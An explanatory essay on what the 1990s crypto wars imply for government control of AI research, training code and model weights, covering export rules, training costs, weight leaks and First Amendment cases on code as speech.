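# What the crypto wars imply for controlling AI models, weights and algorithms

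## The crypto wars and the parts of an AI model

The crypto wars were a long dispute over whether the United States government could limit the publication, export and design of encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The dispute ran from the 1970s to 2000, when the government dropped most of its export restrictions, and it has resurfaced since. Opponents of controls on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the outcome, sometimes with the slogan "you can't ban math", to argue that the government will fail to contain AI as it failed to contain encryption. The strength of this argument depends on which part of an AI system a government tries to control, because only some parts resemble a cipher.

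### Algorithms and keys

An encryption algorithm is a written procedure for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back. A key is a secret value that the procedure takes along with the message. One very old cipher shifts every letter forward in the alphabet by some number of places. The instruction to shift is the algorithm, and the number is the key. With a key of 3, "attack" becomes "dwwdfn".

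Anyone who knows that cipher can break it by trying all 25 shifts. Modern ciphers have far too many keys for such a search. A key of n binary digits, or bits, can take 2ⁿ values, so each added bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion, and a 128-bit key about 3.4 × 10³⁸. (US officials later wrote their export limits in terms of key length.)

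Since the secrecy rests on the key alone, a designer can publish the algorithm and let outside experts look for flaws in it. Relying on a secret algorithm is also riskier, because a leak would expose every device built around it, whereas a user who loses a key can quickly pick a new one. Some of the best ciphers were therefore public documents, which was a problem for any government that wanted to contain encryption.

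### From 1976 to 2000

For much of the twentieth century, almost only governments and their armed forces had strong encryption, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written by advocates of strong encryption. Private users who wanted to write to each other in cipher also had to share a secret key first, which meant sending it ahead by courier or registered mail. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed a way to avoid this, now called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. A stranger can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the owner of the private key can decrypt it.

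US law at the time treated encryption products as weapons. They were on the Munitions List, so anyone exporting one needed a licence from the State Department, which refused most applications for software with long keys. Officials also counted posting a program on the Internet as exporting it.

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), free software written by the computer scientist Philip Zimmermann, tested that rule in 1991. It was one of the first practical tools for encrypting email with public keys. Zimmermann (2021) recalls sending it to a couple of friends for distribution the day before it appeared on the Internet. The upload went only to sites in the United States, as Kehl and colleagues note, but copies reached other countries anyway. Volunteer engineers joined the project, and in September 1992 the group released a second version in ten languages.

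Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating Zimmermann for breaking the arms export law. He maintained throughout that he had not put the program online himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). In January 1996 the prosecutors gave up, and Dubois (1996), his lawyer, posted their letter to a mailing list under the title *News Release*. No court ruled on whether putting the program online was an illegal export. The government could not get the copies back, and Zimmermann thinks the investigation made PGP more popular.

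In April 1993, while that case was still open, the White House proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for telephones. Federal agencies would hold a copy of every key. Designs in which a third party holds a key so that the government can decrypt are called key escrow. Public opposition was already heavy when the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the system in 1994, and the proposal failed.

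*Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) prepared the move of commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The White House (1996) attributed the change to the spread of encryption in civilian life and the value of the market to American business. Exporters still needed licences for many products. Clinton's order also justified controls on encryption software by its "functional capacity" (what the program does) rather than any "informational value" (what a reader can learn from it).

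The last large step was the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, a rule that took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries, usually after a technical review, and programmers could post open-source encryption code online if they notified the bureau of its address. Many sales to foreign governments still required a licence, and embargoes on states such as Iran and North Korea stayed in place. The government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the public, but it kept a reduced system of export control.

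The underlying dispute continued. Kehl and colleagues wrote their history because Apple and Google had announced in 2014 that they would encrypt phones by default, and the FBI had objected. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) treats the crypto wars as ongoing.

### What an AI model consists of

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a program that predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far. Its architecture is the plan of the calculation, which sets how many layers of arithmetic the input passes through and how each layer feeds the next. The weights are the many numbers that the plan leaves blank. Architecture and weights together make up the working model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

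Developers produce the weights by running a program, the training code, rather than by writing them by hand. The program starts with random values. It feeds the model a passage from a large collection of text, the training data, and compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w increases, and η is a small step size. A training run for a large model repeats this over trillions of fragments.

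Running the model, called inference, uses the finished weights without changing them. Training and running both need chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once, usually graphics processors or chips made for AI, but training a model takes far more computing work, or compute, than producing one answer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of training text, and running takes about two per weight for each fragment the model writes. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text would therefore take roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, tens of billions of times more than the roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ needed for a thousand-word answer.

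An AI algorithm, meaning an architecture or training technique that someone can describe in a paper, is separate from the weights it produces. A reader of the paper still has to find the data and pay for the training run to produce the weights.

A model's weights are more like a finished program such as PGP than an encryption key, though no programmer wrote them line by line. Weights and keys are both strings of numbers that an owner may want to keep secret. But a computer picks a key at random in an instant, and the key is worth only as much as the messages it unlocks, while weights are expensive to produce and valuable in themselves.

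*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights other people can download, run and adapt. This is narrower than full open source, because the developer can still keep the training data and code private. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send questions and receive answers over the Internet.

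This difference strongly affects what a government can still do after a model is released. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American AI company, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. It could not have switched off models whose weights were already on other people's disks.

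Closed models can also leak through their answers. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described closed access as a way to offer a capability widely while limiting abuse, for instance by capping how fast a customer can use it. They also warned that outsiders might extract the underlying technology by querying the model. A related technique, distillation, is to send a strong model many questions and train a second model to give similar answers. Developers do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and a rival can try it without permission. The second model picks up part of the first one's ability at lower cost, and its maker never needs to see the original weights. A sound cipher has no comparable weakness, because its designers ensure that its output gives an observer no practical help in finding the key.

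### Several comparisons under one name

Disputes about which form of a technology the law should cover go back to the crypto wars. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook, Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, together with a floppy disk. Kehl and colleagues report that the department let the printed book be exported freely but placed the disk, which contained the same source code, under strict export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, fought a similar question through the courts. Also in 1994, John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described a continuum from a book about cryptography, through source code and compiled programs, to a machine that only encodes and decodes. He said that somewhere along it, full rights give way to none. He thought the government gained from leaving the line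 unclear, since people who had the right to export were afraid to use it.

Brundage and colleagues drew a similar scale for AI, running from a vague description of an achievement, through an outline of the method, to source code with trained models and tutorials. The more a developer shares, the less skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result. But they put source code and trained models together at the open end, so the scale doesn't show the most expensive step, which is training the model. Anyone with PGP's source code could turn it into a working program on an ordinary computer, whereas turning training code into a leading AI model takes a data centre.

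The table sets the forms side by side. The last column gives the claim that "AI is like encryption" amounts to in each case.

| What a government might control | Encryption | AI | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research idea | The 1976 paper on public-key cryptography | A paper on a new architecture or training technique | Nobody can recall an idea after publication |
| Written code | PGP's source code; the code on Karn's disk | Training code; code for running a model | Code is a form of writing, and people can share it like any other text |
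| Finished product | PGP as a working program | Weights, either open for download or closed behind a service | Copies cost almost nothing and cross borders easily |
| Hardware | Ordinary personal computers | Specialised chips, mostly in data centres | The product runs on equipment that anyone can get |
| Built-in mechanism | The Clipper Chip and its escrowed keys | Safeguards in a model; chip features that record or limit use | A mechanism that the government requires will weaken the product, or users will get round it |

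A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by expecting controls on chips to work while thinking it hopeless to suppress a published training technique. The row for finished products combines a claim about open-weight models with one about closed models. The comparison with PGP is weaker for closed models, because a closed model is a service that its owner can withdraw, and PGP never was. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the lesson of the crypto wars only to open-weight models. They argue that export controls struggle against software that people can copy easily, and that open-weight models raise this problem again.

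In 2018, Brundage and 25 colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, listed four similarities between AI and cryptography. Both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of immaterial algorithms, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. The group inferred that the default controls on AI "might be similar" to those that governments had applied to cryptography, but added that this could well be a path to avoid, or at least to take very cautiously.

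The first similarity was already doubtful when the report was written. The report itself notes that AI increasingly runs on partly or fully specialised chips, and suggests that such chips could include features to prevent the copying of models or restrict access. The second similarity fits research papers and code well, but weights, though immaterial, are not algorithms in the same sense. The last two have held up better. They are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because governments control some industrial chemicals that also have wide legitimate uses and can do harm.

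The United States has addressed the parts of AI one at a time. *Mind the Gap* (2024) points out that existing export controls already covered many components of AI systems. Woodward and Rogoyski trace the newer measures: tighter limits on advanced chips from October 2022; a January 2025 rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which the next administration rescinded before the rule's main obligations took effect; and the June 2026 order on access to running models. None of these measures directly restricted the release of open weights or the publication of research, the two cases where AI most resembles 1990s encryption.

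## Whether trained weights are mathematics that cannot be banned

The slogan "you can't ban math" applies a single lesson from encryption to every part of an AI system. As an argument about weights, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Encryption is mathematics.
2. Anyone can rediscover mathematics, write it down and copy it.
3. Government controls on anything of that kind fail, as the controls on encryption did.
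4. A model's weights are mathematics too.
5. So government controls on weights will fail.

Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, states the fourth premise most plainly. Near the end of the Biden administration, he and his partner, Marc Andreessen, discussed AI rules at the White House. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, recorded in February 2026, he recalls telling an official, "At the core, AI is math." He argued that any rule on models would have to forbid some parts of mathematics or limit how much of it people could do. By his account, the official replied that the government could do that and had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

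Andreessen had told the same story in July 2024, when the two men endorsed Donald Trump for president. Fortune (2024) quoted his fear of "linear algebra being declared a state secret". Linear algebra is the arithmetic of large tables of numbers, and it makes up most of the computation in running a language model. But the executive order the two men objected to required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters. It did not restrict linear algebra, and neither would a ban on copying a particular weights file.

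Both investors are partly making a different argument. In Andreessen's telling, the official said that the classified physics research had vanished, and Andreessen fears that a ban would work on AI too. Horowitz says that secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, but he also wonders whether it buried ideas that physicists still need. If it did, a government has kept some mathematics out of circulation for eighty years. That is a reason to dislike such controls, but it is also evidence against premise 3.

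After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the blogger guillermopower put the argument more bluntly in *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics* (2026): "Mathematics cannot be restricted. A file on the internet cannot be unshared." The claim about files is much stronger than the one about mathematics, but it didn't apply to Mythos or Fable, because Anthropic had never put either model's weights on the internet. Jeremy Howard's *Politicians can’t change math* (2024) is about released models, which it describes as big mathematical functions that their new owners can alter.

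The best version of the argument that weights cannot be banned hardly depends on whether they are mathematics. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that export controls work best on physical technology that officials can identify and isolate, such as quantum computers, which need special refrigerators and shielding that are bulky and easy to trace. Model weights are "infinitely replicable at nearly zero marginal cost", and copies of many models are already all over the world. An open-weight model also earns its maker no export revenue that an embargo could cut off. These claims are about copying or trade, so people can check them without first settling what counts as mathematics. However, the argument only covers weights that have already spread. For closed models, Stout wants the developers themselves to police access.

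### Four properties behind one word

The numbered argument fails because "mathematics" means different things in premises 2 and 4. In premise 2 it means a result that a person can work out by reasoning, and in premise 4 it means a large collection of numbers. A telephone directory is also a large collection of numbers, but nobody could work out its contents by reasoning.

People who call encryption mathematics tend to conflate four of its properties. It is abstract, meaning that a cipher is the same in a book, on a disk or in someone's head. It is also short, cheap to recreate without a copy, and cheap to copy.

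RSA, a public-key cipher that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, has all four. The key's owner multiplies two prime numbers to get n, then derives a public exponent e and a private exponent d. A sender encrypts the message m by computing c = mᵉ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. The owner recovers m by computing cᵈ mod n. For example, with the primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and e and d can be 3 and 7. To encrypt the message 4, the sender divides 4³ = 64 by 33 and gets a remainder of 31. The owner then divides 31⁷ by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Real keys use the same method with primes hundreds of digits long.

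In 1995 the British cryptographer Adam Back wrote a working version of RSA in three lines of the programming language Perl. Campaigners printed the code on T-shirts, from which anyone could type it into a computer. The shirts carried a warning that they were munitions under export law.

The history of RSA also supports the part of premise 2 about rediscovery. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had worked out essentially the same method in 1973. GCHQ kept his paper secret until 1997, but the secrecy contained the idea for only four years, because three people in Massachusetts then found it on their own.

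Training algorithms come close to this. The rule for adjusting each weight during training fits on one line, and a complete program for training a small chatbot takes thousands of lines. A competent programmer can write such a program from a published description. Finding out which of many possible techniques works in a very large model takes a lot of expensive experiments, but once somebody has described the technique, others can reproduce it cheaply.

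A weights file can be impractical to print but easy to send and store. At 4 bits each, a common compact format, the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 occupy 1.4 terabytes. Written out as one decimal number, the file would run to about 3.4 trillion digits and fill more than a billion pages at 3,000 digits a page. But a connection that carries a billion bits per second can send it in a little over three hours, and it fits on a disk that costs a few hundred dollars at most.

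Nobody can derive those values from the published architecture, and even Moonshot would get different values if it trained the model again from a different random start. A rival can only train another model with similar abilities. The weights are also of limited help in working out how the model was trained. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes training as a kind of compression that loses information, and compares a finished model to a cake, which doesn't reveal its exact ingredients and method.

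| Property | RSA | A training algorithm | Kimi K3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Yes | Yes | Yes, as any computer file is |
| Short | Yes: three lines of code | Yes: one line for the core rule, thousands for a whole program | No: 2.8 trillion numbers |
| Cheap to reproduce without a copy | Yes | Yes from a published description; often no from scratch | No |
| Cheap to copy | Yes | Yes | Yes: about three hours on a fast connection |

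Being abstract does very little to explain whether something can be controlled, since an unreleased film and a company's payroll are abstract in the same sense, and their owners often manage to keep them private. Shortness mattered more in the 1990s, when people could carry a cipher past the export rules on paper, but fast networks have made it less important. The comparison between ciphers and weights therefore depends on the last two rows, which show that both are cheap to copy but only ciphers are cheap to make.

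### What it costs to make the weights

Estimates of the cost of "training a model" differ enormously, mostly because they count different things. The narrowest figure covers only the final run, which produces the weights a company releases. A wider one adds the computing for research: small experiments, abandoned models and the generation of artificial training data. The widest also includes staff costs.

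Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for the narrow figure. They divide the number of operations in the run by the number one chip actually performs in an hour, then multiply by the chip's hourly price. Their standard chip is Nvidia's H800, which can in theory do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They assume that the main training phase achieves 15 to 35 per cent of this speed and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

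Under these assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs between about $120 million (80 million chip-hours at $1.50 each) and $560 million (187 million at $3.00). The January 2025 rule on closed weights applied above this number of operations. The true cost could be higher, because reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, uses the chips less efficiently.

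Many leading models seem to take less computation than this to train. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The very largest could still have taken more, as a commenter pointed out in reply to backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

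Other estimates for the most expensive training runs are similar. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The record cost of a single run rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. These estimates are rough, and they spread the price of the hardware over its useful life.

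*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, is the standard source for the earlier history. It estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. Woodward and Rogoyski cite it for a range of 2 to 3.5 times a year. A tenfold rise in the 40 months from GPT-4's release to July 2026 works out to a doubling every year, which is at the bottom of that range.

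Research costs several times more than the final runs. Denain and Wu compared the two for three companies, using an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI and stock market filings for China's MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column is calculated from the two before it and covers all the models each company released over roughly a year.

| Company | Period of spending | Computing for research and training | Share for final runs | Final runs, approximately |
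|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $500 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

This is why the low figures that sometimes make headlines can mislead. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people quoted the figure as if it were the cost of building the model from scratch.

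Company totals are larger still. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's own projections, that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, puts the cost of running models at $2.7 billion. That leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, which the available figures don't separate. Spending has since risen sharply. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for answering customers' queries, so the bill is only an upper limit on the cost of training.

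A rival wouldn't necessarily have to pay for all the research. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that learns the answer from papers, rumours or a competitor's model can skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the shares above, since a follower should be able to put more of its computing into final runs. MiniMax fits the idea and Z.ai doesn't, and the authors say that three companies are too few to settle it. (The price of matching a given model also falls quickly over time, and distillation can lower it further.)

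Even with those savings, making a leading model costs something like a million times as much as copying one. RSA has no such gap, because a programmer could write it from a textbook about as easily as copy it. The gap makes weights tempting to steal. It also means that a government that wants to control a model has to deal with only one company, as long as that company holds the only copies.

### Where the argument holds and where it breaks

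Premise 2 is false before a developer releases a model's weights, because outsiders have no file to copy and only a few organisations could afford to make an equivalent. Woodward and Rogoyski record that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of the full weights for 27 July. Before the release, the Chinese government could have prevented it with an order to one company.

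The June 2026 order cut off access to both models, whose weights stayed private. guillermopower still counts the order as a failure, because sixteen days later the Chinese company Zhipu AI reported that it had come close to Mythos in tests of finding software bugs. This argument is about how soon someone else can build a similar product. It could be right even if no one ever copied the weights, and it would apply equally to jet engines.

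Theft is a harder case because it makes premise 2 true of the thief but not of everyone. Two early leaks became public. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on an open forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's early customers leaked one of its models. Both leaks came from copies the developer had given to outsiders. A foreign intelligence service that stole a leading model would have little reason to publish it, since its rivals would gain the same advantage. The control might still work against everyone except the service that stole the model.

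The size of the file also helps the defender somewhat. A 128-bit key fits in a text message, so a thief can send it out in an instant. If a developer caps the traffic leaving its servers at ten megabits per second, a 1.4-terabyte file takes about 13 days to get out, and someone may notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. These limits don't rule out theft, because a thief could compress the weights, steal a smaller model or carry out a disk. Still, whether a theft succeeds depends far more on the developer's security than on whether weights are mathematics.

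The conclusion is mostly right for published weights. People can keep copies in any country, and Gomes thinks a single country's restrictions are unlikely to contain them. By 2025 the website Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models. Running a big model still takes a lot of hardware. Holding Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes in memory would take eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes each, before allowing for working space. This limits who can use the model at full speed, but a company or a government can rent the chips.

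Premise 4 is the weak one here because it adds nothing. Published weights can't be recalled for the same reason a leaked film can't, and films aren't mathematics. The part of premise 2 about rediscovery is also still false. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used the published Llama 2 to build Llama 3, a much better model, because Meta kept the training data and outsiders could only adjust the model they had. A government that failed to stop one release could therefore still achieve something by stopping the next, but it would have to stop every capable developer. Meta's control over Llama's successors did not prevent Chinese companies from training good open-weight models of their own.

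All the premises are nearly true of a small enough model. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published nanochat, a program that trains a simple chatbot from scratch in about four hours on eight rented chips, for roughly $100. Its basic model has about 560 million weights and learns from about 11 billion fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per fragment, training takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 2.7 million times fewer than 10²⁶. A ban on models like this would not work, because anyone with the code and $100 could train another. It would also serve no purpose, since the model is so limited that Karpathy compared talking to it with talking to a small child. The slogan is most accurate for the models that governments have least reason to control, although the models a hobbyist can train for $100 improve every year.

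In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a short program that removed the encryption from DVD films, and in 2000 an American court barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting it. The following year Phil Carmody encoded the program as a prime number. Any computer file is a string of binary digits, so one can read it as a single large number. Carmody compressed the DeCSS source code and tried different extra bytes at the end, which the decompression software would ignore, until the resulting number was prime. It had fewer than 2,000 digits, and anyone who wrote it in binary and decompressed it recovered the DeCSS source code.

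The illegal prime, as people called it, made no difference to the case, even though it seems to show that banning a number is absurd. In late 2001 an appeals court upheld the order against the magazine. DeCSS spread everywhere because it was short and easy to copy, and it was already spreading before anyone encoded it as a prime. Premise 4 fails here because it covers too much. If DeCSS is mathematics because it corresponds to a number, then so is every photograph and medical record. Kimi K3's weights are also a number, with 3.4 trillion digits, but that doesn't settle whether a court should treat publishing them as speech.

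### The lesson of Unix

The security engineer Alec Muffett reaches the slogan's conclusion from experience, without any premise about mathematics. His *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* responds to a report that advised AI developers to keep their weights on a few monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. He thinks this advice is sensible for a company's personnel database but useless for leading AI models. His precedents are encryption, pirated music and, above all, the source code of Unix.

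Unix, the advanced operating system of its day, belonged to the telephone company AT&T. Universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under strict legal terms, which people largely ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code. Muffett dates this regime from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free system that did the same job, became good enough to replace Unix. The companies selling Unix had relied on secrecy and began to compete in earnest only when it was too late. Muffett concludes that the way to stay ahead is to give the technology away and keep improving it faster than anyone else.

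The Unix source code leak is a poor precedent for AI. The code leaked because AT&T had given it to many universities, which needed it for their research. Anthropic can sell answers from Claude to millions of people without giving any of them the weights. The report recommended keeping the weights in a few places, which AT&T could not have done with its source code while still serving the universities.

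The Linux story is more of a threat to the AI companies, but it depends on cheap reproduction. Linus Torvalds began Linux on a personal computer at home, and volunteers around the world added to it a piece at a time. Nobel and colleagues point out that open-weight models don't develop this way. A programmer can read the Linux code, work out what a change will do and send in an improvement, but nobody can do that with one of Kimi K3's weights. Apple could build its Darwin operating system on free Unix-like software because it had the source code, and a company that downloads only a model's weights has no equivalent of that code.

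Muffett makes a stronger case that keeping weights secret has limited value. In less than two years, he writes, the world went from the first big leak of a company's model to hobbyists running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. Companies that could afford to train those models gave them away, and they have continued to do so. Stout reports that even sceptical observers rated Kimi K3 "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. If that is typical, a developer that guards its weights perfectly keeps its lead for perhaps half a year, until somebody else publishes a model about as good.

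## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A government that could stop a model's release in practice may still lack the legal power to do so. If the US government ordered a developer not to publish its weights, the developer could argue that the order violated the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Programmers made the same argument about encryption in the 1990s, and campaigners later shortened it to "code is speech". No court seems to have ruled on whether a weights file is speech. The closest precedents are four appeals decisions. Three date from 1999 to 2001, and the fourth, from February 2026, is about computer files for printing guns.

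People who say "code is speech" often treat coverage and protection as one question. *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a decision about guns, separates them. The First Amendment covers an activity if courts must test restrictions on it against free-speech law. It protects the activity from a restriction if the restriction fails that test. The magazine that posted DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs, persuaded the court that the First Amendment covered the program but still lost its case.

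### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method called Snuffle while studying at Berkeley. He wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining it, but the State Department refused him permission for both. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with him by two votes to one.

The judges' reasoning depended on the difference between source code and object code. Source code is the text a programmer writes, in a language such as Perl. Another program translates it into object code, the 1s and 0s a processor runs. The judges found that cryptographers wrote source code for each other as well as for machines, because it let them state an idea exactly and let colleagues test it. The government said it was concerned only with what the code did once it ran. The majority answered that code could have a function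 and still be expression.

The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing until an official agrees. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after the fact, because speech that an official blocks may never reach anyone. A licensing scheme needs clear criteria, a deadline for each decision and quick access to a judge. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out in comments to the Commerce Department that the export rules lacked these safeguards (CDT, 2024).

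The *Bernstein* opinion covered only source code as cryptographers used it. The judges gave no opinion on object code, because they had no evidence of how people used it to communicate. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it binds no court. The rehearing never took place. Krause writes that the case had become moot, while Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the government settled and let Bernstein post his work.

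Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption code that showed how computers work. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth had and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, since programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

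They dealt with the code's function at the next stage, when a court asks whether the government has a good enough reason for its restriction. How good the reason must be depends on what the restriction targets:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The restriction doesn't affect speech | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The restriction targets what something does and limits speech as a side effect | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden on speech no greater than that aim requires |
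| Strict scrutiny | The restriction targets what people say | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

Prior restraints must also meet extra requirements. In *Junger* the Sixth Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back to a lower court to apply it. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the export rules could stand, although CDT describes the decision as a ruling against the government. The government had relaxed the rules three months earlier.

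The government's side won under the same test in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment covered the DeCSS program, in both source code and object code. But it upheld the order against the magazine that had posted the program, because the law against tools for breaking copy protection applied to DeCSS based on what it made a computer do, regardless of what it might teach a reader.

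The judges also distinguished between audiences. The First Amendment never applies when a programmer uses code to instruct a computer. It may apply when code reaches an ordinary user, if the code tells the user something, but a program does not become speech just because the user has to click a button. The judges presumed that the First Amendment does apply when one programmer passes code to another who can understand it.

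So none of the three decisions left a general rule that code, as speech, is exempt from government controls. One lost its legal force, one left the outcome open, and one let the restriction stand. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that something can be code and still be speech.

### The 2026 ruling on gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send anyone in the state, other than a licensed manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun. The company and a gun-rights group sued. After a long dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, they lost in the lower court and appealed to the Third Circuit.

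On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against them too. Krause, writing for the three judges, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison with musical scores because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She added that protecting all code would call into question laws against spreading ransomware. She found a closer comparison in an older case about aeronautical charts. A different appeals court had treated a book about mushrooms as speech but a chart as more like a compass, even though the book and the chart both convey information.

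At least in the Third Circuit, whether the First Amendment covers code now depends on five factors: the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom through it, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything.

The judges did not decide whether gun files pass this test. The company had listed its file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it had not explained what the files contained, how people used them, or which ones the law prohibited. It had declined the lower court's invitation to add these details.

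Blackman (2020), one of the company's lawyers, argues in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* that the First Amendment protects data. If all information were speech, weights would easily qualify, but the argument failed in this case. Blackman relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on selling records of doctors' prescriptions. Krause read *Sorrell* more narrowly, saying that the justices assumed the records were a mere commodity and struck the law down because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked.

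Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August, asks the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The company argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a judge should consider the function of code. In the Sixth Circuit, under *Junger*, function affects only how strictly a court tests the restriction, while the Third Circuit's new ruling allows function to keep the First Amendment from applying at all. New Jersey declined to respond until the justices asked it to, which suggests that at least one of them was interested. The last entry on the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), case number 26-184, is the state's opposing brief of 25 November, and the justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case.

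Until they do, the ruling binds federal courts only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Within two weeks of the ruling, according to the petition, a federal court in Florida had called the reasoning persuasive and used the five factors to deny temporary relief in another case. But most large American AI developers are in California, where the Ninth Circuit has had no binding decision on the question since it withdrew *Bernstein*.

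### Applying the five factors to AI

The factors give different results for three things an AI developer might publish.

| Factor | Paper on a training method | Training code | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Prose, equations and diagrams | Source code that programmers can read | Billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can read unaided |
| Use | People read it | People read it, change it and run it | People mostly run it; some adjust or study it |
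| Who communicates with whom | Researcher to researcher | Programmer to programmer, and programmer to machine | Developer to machine; arguably also developer to user, through the model's answers |
| Purpose | To explain an idea | To show a method and carry it out | To make the model work on other people's computers |
| What it communicates | The method and the evidence for it | The exact steps of the method | Patterns from the training text, but no message that anyone could state |
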